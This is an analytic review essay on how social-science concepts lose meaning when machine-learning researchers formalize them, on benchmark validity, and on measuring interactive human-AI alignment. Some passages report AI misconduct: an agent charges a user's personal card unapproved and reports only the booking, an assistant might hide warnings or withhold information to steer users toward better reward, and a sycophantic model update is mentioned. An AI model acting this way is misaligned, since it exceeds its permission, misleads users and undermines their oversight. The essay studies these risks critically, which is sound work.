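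| Disparate impact | The gap in selection rates | Poor guide to unlawful discrimination | A ratio can pass with no reasons examined | Widespread, effective mainly under examination |
| Common ground | Joint work in Traum's model, little elsewhere | Best in joint tasks and matched histories | Depends on what developers reward | Assistants ask questions but record agreement badly |
| Trust | Ability, rarely benevolence | Reliance is a poor stand-in | Simple scores are easy to exploit | A policy slogan and a research measure |
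| Deliberation | Different parts in different systems | Shows acceptance, not shared reasoning | Mostly untested | Widest where people discuss least |
| Preference | The order of options | Tracks choices better than interests | Flattery and magnified majorities | Hundreds of millions of users |
| Contextual integrity | The five parameters | Good for written rules | Assistants may withhold too much | More in policy language than in decisions |

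No concept does well in every column, and the most faithful versions are not the most widely used. Traum's model of grounding and the 2006 privacy logic kept much of their source theories but stayed in research. Reward models, which kept little of theirs, are in daily use, partly because comparisons are cheap to collect. Critics can also find more failures in a widely used concept, so preference may look worse here than concepts nobody has tried at that scale.

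Most of the formal versions also dropped a step where someone must give or judge reasons, such as an appeal, a business-necessity defense or a reply to an objection.

### Six possible explanations

Contextual integrity, with its five parameters, suggests that a theory survives formalization better if it already has separate parts. Traum could likewise break Clark and Schaefer's phases down into acts. But people can also take some parts and leave the rest. Disparate impact had three distinct stages, and the toolkits took only a rule of thumb from the first. Mayer and colleagues' theory of trust also had separate parts, and computer scientists mostly kept ability. Having separate parts therefore helps explain why what survives is intact, but not how much of the theory survives. The parts that survived were often the easiest to record, since employers already have selection rates on file but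 nobody routinely records benevolence.

Agreement within the source field explains less. Fairness and deliberation fit the pattern. Testing specialists never settled on a definition of fairness, and machine-learning researchers inherited the disagreement. Deliberation theorists disagreed about consensus, and the systems went in different directions. Disparate impact and preference don't fit. The law had laid down a procedure for disparate impact, but the 2015 metric left most of it out. Psychologists and statisticians shared a formula for preference that passed into machine learning almost unchanged, and the problems came from what developers used it for.

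A concept may also fare better when people from its own field help formalize it. Contextual integrity gives this only weak support, since later teams kept the five parameters without Nissenbaum's help. Early research on test fairness is a counterexample, because specialists in testing wrote the definitions themselves and still left out much of what the public meant by fairness.

Another possibility is that processes lose more in formalization than states do. A dataset usually records what people decided and not how they got there, which fits the cases of disparate impact, deliberation and procedural fairness. Traum's model is the clearest exception, because it represents a process by recording each step, as does Chen and colleagues' ledger. Both show that a process can be formalized if someone does the work of recording its steps. Preference is an exception of the opposite kind. Choice theorists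 treat it as a state, yet the formal version lost its intensity and the reasons behind it.

The evidence is better that the institution around the number matters, because lending and hiring used much the same ratio under different institutions. Examinations pushed lenders to act on a low ratio, while employers in New York only had to publish theirs. Lending and hiring differ in other ways too, so the comparison is imperfect. Polis had the most influence where officials had arranged to discuss the results. But having a procedure isn't always enough. Neither OpenAI's expert testers nor the doctors who reviewed the health-care software's suggestions changed the outcome much. A procedure seems to help only when the people who run it can overrule the number and have some reason to do so.

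Finally, a measure might fail because developers train on it. Preference fits this explanation best. Common ground fits it partly, since the effect depended on what developers rewarded. Deliberative alignment is a counterexample, because models learned the written policy well. Fairness and disparate impact had lost their procedures before anyone trained a model on them. Training on a measure can therefore explain some of the failures, but not what the definitions had already left out.

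The institution and the separate parts are the explanations that hold up best. The separate parts affect what gets into the formula, and the institution affects whether anybody acts on the result.

### Why researchers narrow a concept

Researchers also disagree about why people who formalize a concept so often treat a measure as if it were the concept itself. Jacobs and Wallach attribute this to training, because measurement modeling is basic to the quantitative social sciences but has traditionally played no role in computer science.

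Radford and Joseph similarly describe researchers who use whatever data they have and rely on intuition where they lack theory. Suppose someone wants to infer Americans' party loyalties from their tweets. Theories of partisan identity hold that people are Democrats because they identify with Democrats, so it is better to look at whose side people take in an argument than at the policies they support. A researcher relying on intuition might look at policies instead, but a model that counted policy positions might have classed Donald Trump as a moderate because he praised public health care as a candidate.

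Mussgnug, in *AI Operationalism*, objects that equating a concept with its measure can also be useful to the researcher. The main example is a 2015 study by Joshua Blumenstock and colleagues, which set out to predict poverty in Rwanda from mobile phone records. The researchers had call records for nearly all of the country's subscribers but didn't know who was poor. They took these steps:

1. They telephoned about 900 subscribers and asked what assets they owned.
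2. They combined the answers into a wealth index, imitating one from the Demographic and Health Survey, a household survey used in many developing countries.
3. They trained a model to predict this index from the call records.
4. They averaged the predictions by district and compared them with the real survey, which gave a correlation of *r* = 0.916.

A correlation that high accounts for about 84% of the variation between districts. But it compares one wealth index with another, so it doesn't show that either one captures poverty in the sense that matters to a government. Mussgnug points out that the index covers things like housing, televisions and cars, which families don't gain or lose quickly. A failed harvest would be slow to show up in the index, although the main selling point of phone data is frequent updates for governments. Scores from different years or countries aren't comparable,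 and development agencies use the index less than other measures. Machine-learning researchers like it because it is free, widely available and easier to predict from phone or satellite data than income or consumption.

This leaves a gap between what the model predicts and what a policymaker needs, and calling the prediction "poverty" hides it. Mussgnug doesn't claim that anyone intended this, but gives two reasons to think ignorance doesn't fully explain it. First, researchers seem to equate the concept with its measure most often when the measure is convenient and its relevance is doubtful, and less often when they predict an established poverty measure. Second, they could have written "predicting the wealth index" without any training in measurement theory.

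The second reason is weaker than it looks, because "poverty" also makes a shorter and clearer title. Mussgnug answers a related excuse, that journals limit article length, by noting that most of these studies don't discuss the concept in their long supplements either. The first reason would be strong evidence if somebody had counted the papers, but it rests on a handful of contrasting ones.

Mussgnug calls the practice "AI operationalism". The physicist Percy Bridgman wrote in 1927 that a concept means nothing more than the operations used to measure it, and the psychologist Edwin Boring had already said that intelligence is what the tests test. If poverty is simply whatever the index measures, a critic who says the index misses something is talking about a different concept, and the only question left is how accurately the model predicts the index. Mussgnug still thinks operational definitions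 can help start research in young fields, provided researchers say the definitions are provisional.

The fifteen data scientists whom Guerdan and colleagues interviewed fit neither account very well. They improvised with whatever data they had, and judged a target variable by its validity, simplicity, cost, predictability and ease of transfer to other settings. One wanted to predict complications of diabetes and began with heart disease, but found it hard to predict and switched to kidney function. Kidney function was easier to predict because it was closely related to the measurements already in the model, but this also made it less clear that the model had found anything new.

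Other interviewees took validity seriously without using the textbook terms. One had no data on students' work ethic, so they used the gap between a student's actual grades and the grades predicted from the student's test scores. While teaching a freshman class, this person noticed that students who scored low on this measure were more willing to copy homework. Another abandoned a model for detecting celiac disease because doctors had tested only patients who already looked ill, while the clinic wanted to screen everybody. These interviews partly contradict an earlier paper by Mussgnug, which argued that people who recast measurement as prediction avoid questions of validity. However, the researchers recruited from their own professional networks, so the interviews may overrepresent careful practitioners.

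None of these explanations easily fits every case. Lack of training in measurement can't explain why test makers in the 1960s and 1970s never agreed on a measure of fairness, because they were well trained in it. Lack of data explains why CarCorp fell back on credit scores, but it doesn't explain the label used in the health-care software, because hospital records already contained the chronic conditions that made a better one. The usefulness of the name may help explain why some toolkits called a ratio "disparate impact", but the most downloaded toolkit didn't use that name.

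### What would help

Some evidence suggests that lack of training isn't the whole problem, and that courses and social-science colleagues won't be enough to fix it. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) found that social scientists' practices for checking measurements they make with language models were "limited and inconsistent". The researchers relied mostly on convergent validity, and six papers reported no validation at all for some of their measurements.

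If researchers benefit from the broader word, training won't give them a reason to stop using it. Reviewers, funders or customers would have to ask how the measure supports the claim, for example which aid decisions an index of household assets can inform.

Guerdan and colleagues expect little from stricter planning unless projects also get more data. Some researchers have proposed that teams fix their target variable before training any models, but data scientists often discover what their data can support only by trying. Guerdan and colleagues instead suggest that teams agree at the start on a minimum standard for each criterion, because otherwise they may lower their standard for validity a little with every revision. Teams should also have better tools for estimating whether new data would be worth collecting. These remedies are compatible, and a team that lacks both data and training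 would need several of them.

Sometimes it may be right not to measure. *AI and the social sciences* (2022) discusses questionnaires for predicting reoffending and notes that an answer doesn't necessarily show whether the behavior of interest is present. It says practitioners should consider whether a questionnaire can measure the variable at all.

### Whether benchmarks are improving

Tests of language models are a good place to check whether researchers have learned from these problems, because developers publish so many of them. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024:

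| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Define what they measure | 78.2% |
| Give some evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compare results with similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| Use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

The first two figures overstate how well the papers defined their concepts and supported their validity. Almost half of the definitions were of contested concepts, such as harmlessness, and a mere suggestion that the design captured what users want could count as evidence of validity. Two reviewers coding the same paper agreed only moderately well, so the percentages are approximate.

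Bean and colleagues also describe how a borrowed test can mislead. Students take the AIME, an American mathematics exam, without calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score on it wouldn't predict how well the model handles larger numbers.

A definition can be too vague to establish what a benchmark measures. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested this by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They set aside eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or had formatting problems, then checked the convergent and discriminant validity of the rest by comparing how each one ranked the models.

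Benchmarks for the same safety concept often correlated only weakly with each other. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, many of the correlations were close to zero or negative. Among ability benchmarks, however, tests of "reasoning" correlated with tests of "knowledge" about as well as with each other, so the two labels may refer to the same thing.

Sharing a scoring format predicted agreement between benchmarks about twice as strongly as being intended to measure the same concept (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When the researchers classified scoring format only by whether a language model did the scoring, sharing a concept no longer predicted agreement.

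BBQ is a test of social bias, and its accuracy score is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model. Desai and colleagues found that this score agreed better with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer John because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

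Tests of over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) did much better. Researchers had created them to catch a specific failure that tests of refusal miss, and the two kinds of test ranked models in nearly opposite orders. This suggests that it helps to decide in advance how a concept differs from related ones. Weak agreement among tests isn't always a fault, since a concept such as bias may have several parts that aren't correlated. Strong agreement between tests of reasoning and tests of knowledge may also arise because some models are better at nearly everything.

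Wallach and colleagues want developers to treat evaluation as a measurement problem of the kind social scientists face. One practical advantage is that more people can object to a written definition than to a scoring program. In one of their examples, a team that wants to measure text demeaning social groups lists patterns such as comparing people to animals. Disabled people could read the list and point out that it omits calling them "inspirational", but they would struggle to find that gap in code. Wallach and colleagues concede that adopting their approach would take a lot of work, but reply that any improvement on current practice would too.

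Institutions have started to ask for some of this. NeurIPS (2026), a leading machine-learning conference, renamed its datasets and benchmarks track "Evaluations & Datasets" and now asks authors who introduce a dataset to explain which claims the data can support and under what assumptions. Its reviewing guidelines ask reviewers to judge how rigorously a benchmark's tasks were designed. But the mandatory checks for benchmark papers concern anonymity, code and data files, and none requires evidence of validity. NIST, the American standards agency, said in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a request for comments that closed in March 2026, that consistent practices for supporting validity and reproducibility were "only beginning to emerge".

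Researchers disagree about how much attention validity now gets. *Correct codes for the wrong reasons* (2026) describes a growing body of work that treats construct validity as a central question for language models, while *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) says that validity has received limited attention in AI evaluation. Both can be right if more people are writing about validity but most benchmark developers haven't changed how they work.

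There is no good data on whether practice has changed since Bean and colleagues' review, whose sample ends in 2024. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) audited papers from 2024 to 2026 that use a language model as a judge, and found that about 46% of the eligible ones reported uncertainty, compared with 16% in the earlier review. The two reviews cover different kinds of paper, so the difference isn't evidence of a trend.

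### What seven cases can't settle

Six yes-or-no explanations can combine in 64 ways, and seven cases cover at most seven of those combinations. With so few cases, it is easy to find a pattern that an eighth case would break. The seven cases are also not independent, because disparate impact became a fairness metric and the Habermas Machine depends on a reward model of preferences.

Critics wrote much of the record, and they had reason to look for what was missing. A concept that passed into machine learning without trouble would have attracted fewer articles, and one that nobody managed to formalize would have left no metric to criticize. The evidence on benchmarks has a narrower version of this problem, because some of it comes from the same researchers. Hanna Wallach and Abigail Jacobs co-wrote *Measurement and Fairness*, the 2025 position paper and the 2026 test of 56 benchmarks. A review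 by a different team, Bean and colleagues, also found weaknesses in almost every benchmark it examined.

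## What the record predicts for interactive alignment

Even so, the cases can suggest what may happen to the next concepts machine-learning researchers borrow. Interactive alignment is a good test because its researchers have named the concepts they want to use but only begun to measure them.

### Four versions of the idea

People who use ordinary software choose each operation, such as deleting a word. People who use an AI system describe the result they want and leave the operations to the system. Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive AI Alignment*, argue that the person and the system therefore have to align on three things. Their running example is someone who asks a coding assistant for a to-do-list app:

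- *Specification alignment* concerns what to produce. The assistant first describes the app it plans to write, including its features and programming language.
- *Process alignment* concerns how to produce it. The assistant names the code libraries it will use, and the user can object.
- *Evaluation alignment* concerns whether the user can check and understand the result, for example by running the app in a safe environment.

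Terry and colleagues consider only users who work directly with a system toward a specific goal. They largely leave out deceptive AI and systems that exploit loopholes in their instructions.

*Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more than 400 papers and concluded that researchers often treat alignment as static and one-way. Its concept of *bidirectional alignment* adds "aligning humans to AI", which means helping people understand, criticize, work with and adapt to AI systems. A 2025 workshop on the idea received more than 100 submissions. *Human-AI Interaction Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a 2026 workshop, lists as its first goal to "operationalize" values such as fairness, agency and responsibility. Several of the earlier concepts lost most of their meaning when researchers operationalized them.

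In *SPEAR*, Long and Chilton (October 2026) added two kinds of alignment to Terry and colleagues' three. *Adaptation* concerns what an agent should carry over from past interactions, and *recalibration* concerns how people adjust their trust and habits. They define alignment as the process by which people and AI systems "develop, maintain, and repair shared understanding, appropriate agency, and calibrated reliance". In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to book a flight to a conference. The company's payment account has expired, so the agent charges the user's personal card and reports only that the flight is booked. The agent treated permission to book the flight as if it included choosing who pays.

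Such process definitions are becoming more common. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reviewed 172 papers and also defined value alignment as an ongoing process between people and agents. They found that existing definitions were often shallow and that some papers gave none.

### An objective for whole histories

The fourth version has a formula. Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*, drew on a workshop with 70 participants, about half from machine learning and half from the social sciences. Standard preference training scores one answer at a time. They propose to score everything that the person and the AI do together:

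maximize E[ sum over all steps of *r*(*x*, *h*, *a*; past) ]

At each step, *x* is the situation, *h* is what the person does, *a* is what the AI does, and "past" is the history so far. *r* is the reward for that step, and E is the average over possible histories. Developers can change only the AI's behavior, but the person's behavior changes in response.

*Complementarity* is the case in which the two do better together than either would alone:

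*r*(*x*, *h*, *a*; past) > the larger of *r*(*x*, *h*, nothing; past) and *r*(*x*, nothing, *a*; past)

The paper's example is a developer who accepts a coding assistant's suggestions quickly at first, becomes cautious after some errors, and relaxes again when the assistant proves reliable. An assistant trained to please the developer at each step might never mention its doubts, even though mentioning them could be beneficial over a whole project.

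Chen and colleagues want the joint work to produce correct, maintainable code while the developer keeps appropriate oversight. The formula can include these goals in *r*, but it doesn't specify how to measure or weigh them. Suppose one assistant writes whole features at once, 95% of them work, and the developer reads 10% of the code. With a second assistant, which stops to explain, 93% of the features work and the developer reads 60% of the code. If the reward is the share of features that work plus *w* times the share of code read, the second assistant scores higher whenever *w* is above 0.04. Someone has to choose *w*, as someone had to choose Darlington's *k* for college admissions. The share of code read is also only a proxy for oversight, since a developer can scroll through code without thinking. Maintainability may not become clear until somebody tries to change the program a year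 later, after the recorded history has ended.

The inequality also misses any skill the developer loses over time, because it compares scores measured at the same point. Suppose that the developer's work scores 70 alone, the assistant's scores 60, and together they score 75. After a year of heavy reliance, the developer scores only 50 alone, the assistant still scores 60, and together they score 65. The inequality holds both times, although the pair now does worse than the developer once did alone. A reward that penalized lost skill could correct for this, but it would require measuring the developer's skill.

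The formula is still useful because it shows clearly what single-answer training leaves out, and Chen and colleagues offer it as the start of a research agenda. The barrier workshop participants named most often was a lack of theory about how people and AI interact.

### Knowing who knows what

These programmes borrow four main concepts from the study of people working together. Machine learning researchers have already used two of them, common ground and trust. The other two, transactive memory and shared mental models, come from research on teams.

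*Transactive memory* is a group's shared knowledge of who knows what. Daniel Wegner and colleagues introduced the idea in 1985. In a software team, one person may know the database and another the payment system, and nobody has to know both if everyone knows whom to ask. Researchers usually look for three signs of it: members specialize, trust one another's expertise, and coordinate their work smoothly.

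For *The GenAI Who Knew Too Little*, Meske, Hermanns and Brachten (2026) interviewed 14 people who regularly used generative AI at work and found each sign in an altered form. The users learned what the AI was good at, but it retained information about their expertise only temporarily. They credited it with expertise but still checked its work. One said that "the AI is very reliable at spreading fake news". They also had to direct almost everything themselves. The finding about temporary memory depends on the product, since some personal agents now keep lasting records of their users.

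Researchers disagree about whether the concept applies to AI. *When AI Joins the Team!* (2026) treats credibility as a judgment about human teammates and trust in AI as a separate construct. It also suggests that developers who ask an AI instead of a colleague may lose track of what their colleagues know. By contrast, *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* (2026) describes a questionnaire that applies all three signs to a person's partnership with AI.

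Engineers have already used the term "transactive memory system" for something else. *United Minds or Isolated Agents?* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) builds one for groups of language-model agents as a running summary of what they agree on, what remains open and who seems to know what, so that they don't have to reread their whole discussion. The summary keeps some trace of expertise, but it is closer to the minutes of a meeting than to memory divided among a group's members.

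### Construct or metaphor

The fourth concept, the shared mental model, is defined in a passage quoted by UC San Diego's *Shared Mental Models* as the representations team members hold of themselves, their task and how they work together on it. *Team Mental Models and Team Performance* (Lim and Klein, 2006) explains that these models let people predict their teammates' actions when there is no time to talk. In a trauma team, for example, a surgeon and a nurse can each prepare for the other's next move. One influential version of the theory has four models, covering the equipment, the task, how the team interacts and the teammates.

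Organizational psychologists doubted this concept long before computer scientists took it up. A team has no brain in which to keep a model. In *Team Mental Model: Construct or Metaphor?*, Klimoski and Mohammed (1994) wrote that the revived idea of a group mind needed critical examination, though they thought the construct could help explain why some teams perform better than others. Mohammed and others later titled a review covering 15 years *Metaphor no more* (2010).

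Team cognition researchers had become more confident than their measurements justified. A 2010 review found more than 50 terms for different operationalizations of team cognition (cited in Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues, 2017). *Measuring Shared Team Mental Models* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010) found that teams with more similar models performed better however researchers measured similarity. But only measures of how people organized their knowledge predicted how well a team worked together. A computer scientist who borrows "shared mental models" therefore has to choose among instruments that give different results.

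The concept is also harder to apply to machines. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025) describes work that scored how similar teammates' mental models were. It also describes a study of teams that mixed people and artificial agents, in which the researchers had no way to evaluate the agents' models. Researchers can ask a language model the same questions they ask people, but its answers may not reveal what guides its actions.

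### Whether people and AI do better together

The evidence on complementarity is discouraging on average. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, did the same for generative AI, using AI agents to find and code 420 papers. The numbers below are differences in average performance, measured in standard deviations:

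| People with AI, compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Whichever did better alone, people or AI | −0.23 | −0.35 |

AI helped people, but on average people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The two analyses share few studies, which makes their agreement more convincing. The loss looks larger in 2026, but the margins of error overlap, so this isn't evidence that it grew.

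The averages combine very different results. In the 2024 analysis, combinations gained 0.46 when people were better than the AI and lost 0.54 when the AI was better. One experiment found both outcomes using the same interface for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. On fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and people with the AI 69%, so they would have done better to follow the AI every time. On pictures of birds, people alone scored 81% and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI. If so, complementarity may become rarer as AI overtakes people at more tasks, unless people and AI divide the work differently.

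Dividing the work between the person and the AI might help. In most of the 2024 experiments, each made the whole decision and the person then made the final choice. Only three experiments assigned them separate parts in advance, and the average gain of 0.22 in those experiments was not statistically significant. In the 2026 analysis, some division of labor was associated with better results, but studies that divided the work may also have differed in other ways.

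The better-than-either test also needs a result for the AI working alone, and only 171 of the 1,955 results in the 2026 analysis had one. The studies behind those 171 results may not be typical. They also measured only performance, and there are other reasons to keep a person involved, such as legal responsibility.

### Seven predictions

Researchers have already begun to turn the programmes into scores. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) made an eight-item rubric, mostly from Terry's and Shen's frameworks, and applied it to 16 benchmarks. None measured whether an answer helps the user check it. Two got full marks for measuring grounding, although one tests a single decision to ask or answer and the other covers a whole joint task between partners.

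The seven cases suggest what will happen as more measurements appear. The first three predictions will be tested against what researchers do in papers from 2027 and 2028 that cite these programmes. The cutoffs of one half are arbitrary, but they make the predictions falsifiable.

1. **Shared understanding will become a count of questions.** Counting grounding acts was cheaper than building joint tasks, and the same is true here. Most papers that measure shared understanding will count clarifying questions, confirmations or repairs. The prediction is wrong if at least half instead use joint tasks, or test whether a system's later behavior depends on what the user agreed to.

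2. **Calibrated reliance will become a reliance rate.** This happened in research on trust. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DoubleAgents*, tested a system that invites and schedules seminar speakers. Ten participants rated their reliance on it at 4.90 out of 7 after the first session and 5.75 after the second. The paper presents growing comfort with delegation as a good result, but the ratings don't show whether people relied on the system in the right cases. The prediction is wrong if at least half of the papers that measure reliance report it separately for correct and incorrect outputs.

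3. **Transactive memory will survive as a directory.** Like contextual integrity, it has separate parts, so more of it should survive than of shared mental models. Developers already know which tool or agent does what, so that part is easy to record. Whether a source deserves belief will probably drop out, as benevolence did from trust. The prediction is wrong if most systems that use the term also track how reliable each member has been, including the person, and assign work accordingly.

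4. **Simulated users will stand in for people.** CollabLLM's developers already trained it this way, and others have the same incentive. Chen and colleagues note that reinforcement learning needs a lot of data and that human interaction data are expensive. Improvements will therefore usually be smaller with real people than with simulated ones. The prediction is wrong if studies that use the same measure for both find no such difference on average.

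5. **Training on satisfaction will make users less careful.** This combines the sycophantic GPT-4o update with the finding that people who had answered an assistant's questions caught fewer of its errors. The test is to plant errors in a model's work before and after it has been trained on a reward that includes user ratings. The prediction is wrong if users catch as many errors after the training as before.

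6. **"Complementarity" will come to mean that AI helps people.** Toolkits took the simplest part of the disparate-impact procedure and kept the name. Here the simplest part is the comparison with people alone. The prediction is wrong if more than half of the results from studies published in 2028 include the AI alone, compared with 9% in the 2026 analysis. That analysis updates itself, so this will be easy to check.

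7. **Permissions will survive well.** Rules about what an agent may do, for whom and on what terms resemble the privacy rules that researchers wrote in logic. Software can also record each permission, as the ledger for personal agents did. An agent with such a record should have noticed that nobody had approved the personal card. The prediction is wrong if agents with permission records do no better than agents with ordinary memory at telling accepted proposals from ignored ones.

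DoubleAgents already fits the second and fourth predictions, so they are less risky than they look. Its laboratory study used simulated speakers, and the researchers checked them only by asking participants how realistic they seemed. When an organizer used the system with real speakers, more simulation was needed along the way because "real life is super complex".

The researchers could also prove some of the predictions wrong by acting on their own warnings. Long and Chilton write that more trust, less checking and broader delegation aren't necessarily improvements. If later work on SPEAR measures reliance accordingly, the second prediction may well fail.

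### Teaching users or steering them

A system rewarded for later outcomes has a reason to influence the user's later actions. If the developer tends to throw away good code after seeing a warning, an assistant could learn to hide minor warnings, because interactions without them end better. It could also learn to explain which warnings matter. The objective distinguishes between these two strategies only by their results.

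Theorists study this problem using *assistance games*, in which an AI tries to help a person achieve a goal that it has to infer from the person's behavior. Chen and colleagues cite work by Scott Emmons and others on games in which neither party sees everything, and warn that a system might withhold information or make a user more skeptical to improve long-run performance, even if its goal is to help.

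Chen and colleagues answer that these risks make the research more necessary. That is a reasonable defense of studying such systems, but not of deploying them. Developers could forbid some kinds of influence, for example by requiring an assistant to report every failed test. Such a rule would be separate from the reward, so a better outcome couldn't outweigh it.

### Concepts written in prose

Many of the seven cases date from a time when a program needed a formula or a label, whereas a language model can work from a paragraph of text. A developer could give it the whole disparate-impact procedure, including business necessity and the search for alternatives, and ask it to assess a hiring tool. Developers already use constitutions, safety policies and rubrics in somewhat this way.

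Long and colleagues provide a small example in DoubleAgents, where users write their rules as ordinary sentences, such as "Zoom is allowed". The system must notice when a speaker's reply raises something no rule covers. In a test with 100 scenarios, it was right 79% of the time without examples, 88% with examples, and 93% with examples and the written rules.

I think this is the best reason to doubt that the past will repeat, because prose can keep parts of a concept that a ratio leaves out. But someone still has to check whether a model applies the text correctly. Vishwarupe and colleagues compared three leading models in 180 conversations and found that the same written instruction to help users check answers raised one model's score to the maximum and had no measurable effect on another's. If developers then train on the concept, a grader has to turn its judgment into a reward, which is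 usually a number again.

The objection therefore weakens the first three predictions most, since a model could grade whole conversations for signs of misunderstanding instead of counting questions. The objection affects the other predictions less because, for instance, a written definition of complementarity doesn't supply the missing results for AI working alone.

### Workflows and autonomous agents

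Another objection is that complementarity depends on how people organize the work and has little to do with how models are trained. The meta-analyses partly support this, since division of labor was associated with better results. Vishwarupe and colleagues also give the example of two clinics that use the same model. One clinic relays the model's first answer, while the other makes the model ask about medications and allergies before it recommends anything. This makes the second clinic safer without any change to the model.

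Chen and colleagues reply that a model's behavior affects what people notice, check and delegate, so the effects of training and workflow are hard to separate. The CollabLLM study gives this some support, because training the model saved users time and prompting it did not. Experiments that vary the training and the workflow separately could show which matters more for a given task. Until then, a team that wants complementarity should probably first try dividing the work between people and the model, because that is cheaper than retraining.

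Finally, there may be less interaction to align if agents work alone for long periods, so some researchers would concentrate on what autonomous systems do by themselves or with one another. Chen and colleagues see their approach as adding to that work, which seems right. The interactive programmes offer little protection against an agent that deliberately deceives its user, a problem that Terry and colleagues largely set aside.

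But when agents interact less with users, the remaining interaction matters at least as much. An agent that works for a day needs clear instructions and limits at the start, and the user needs a way to check the work at the end. A good agent might ask only one question in that time, about whose card to charge, and a benchmark that counts questions would give it a low score.
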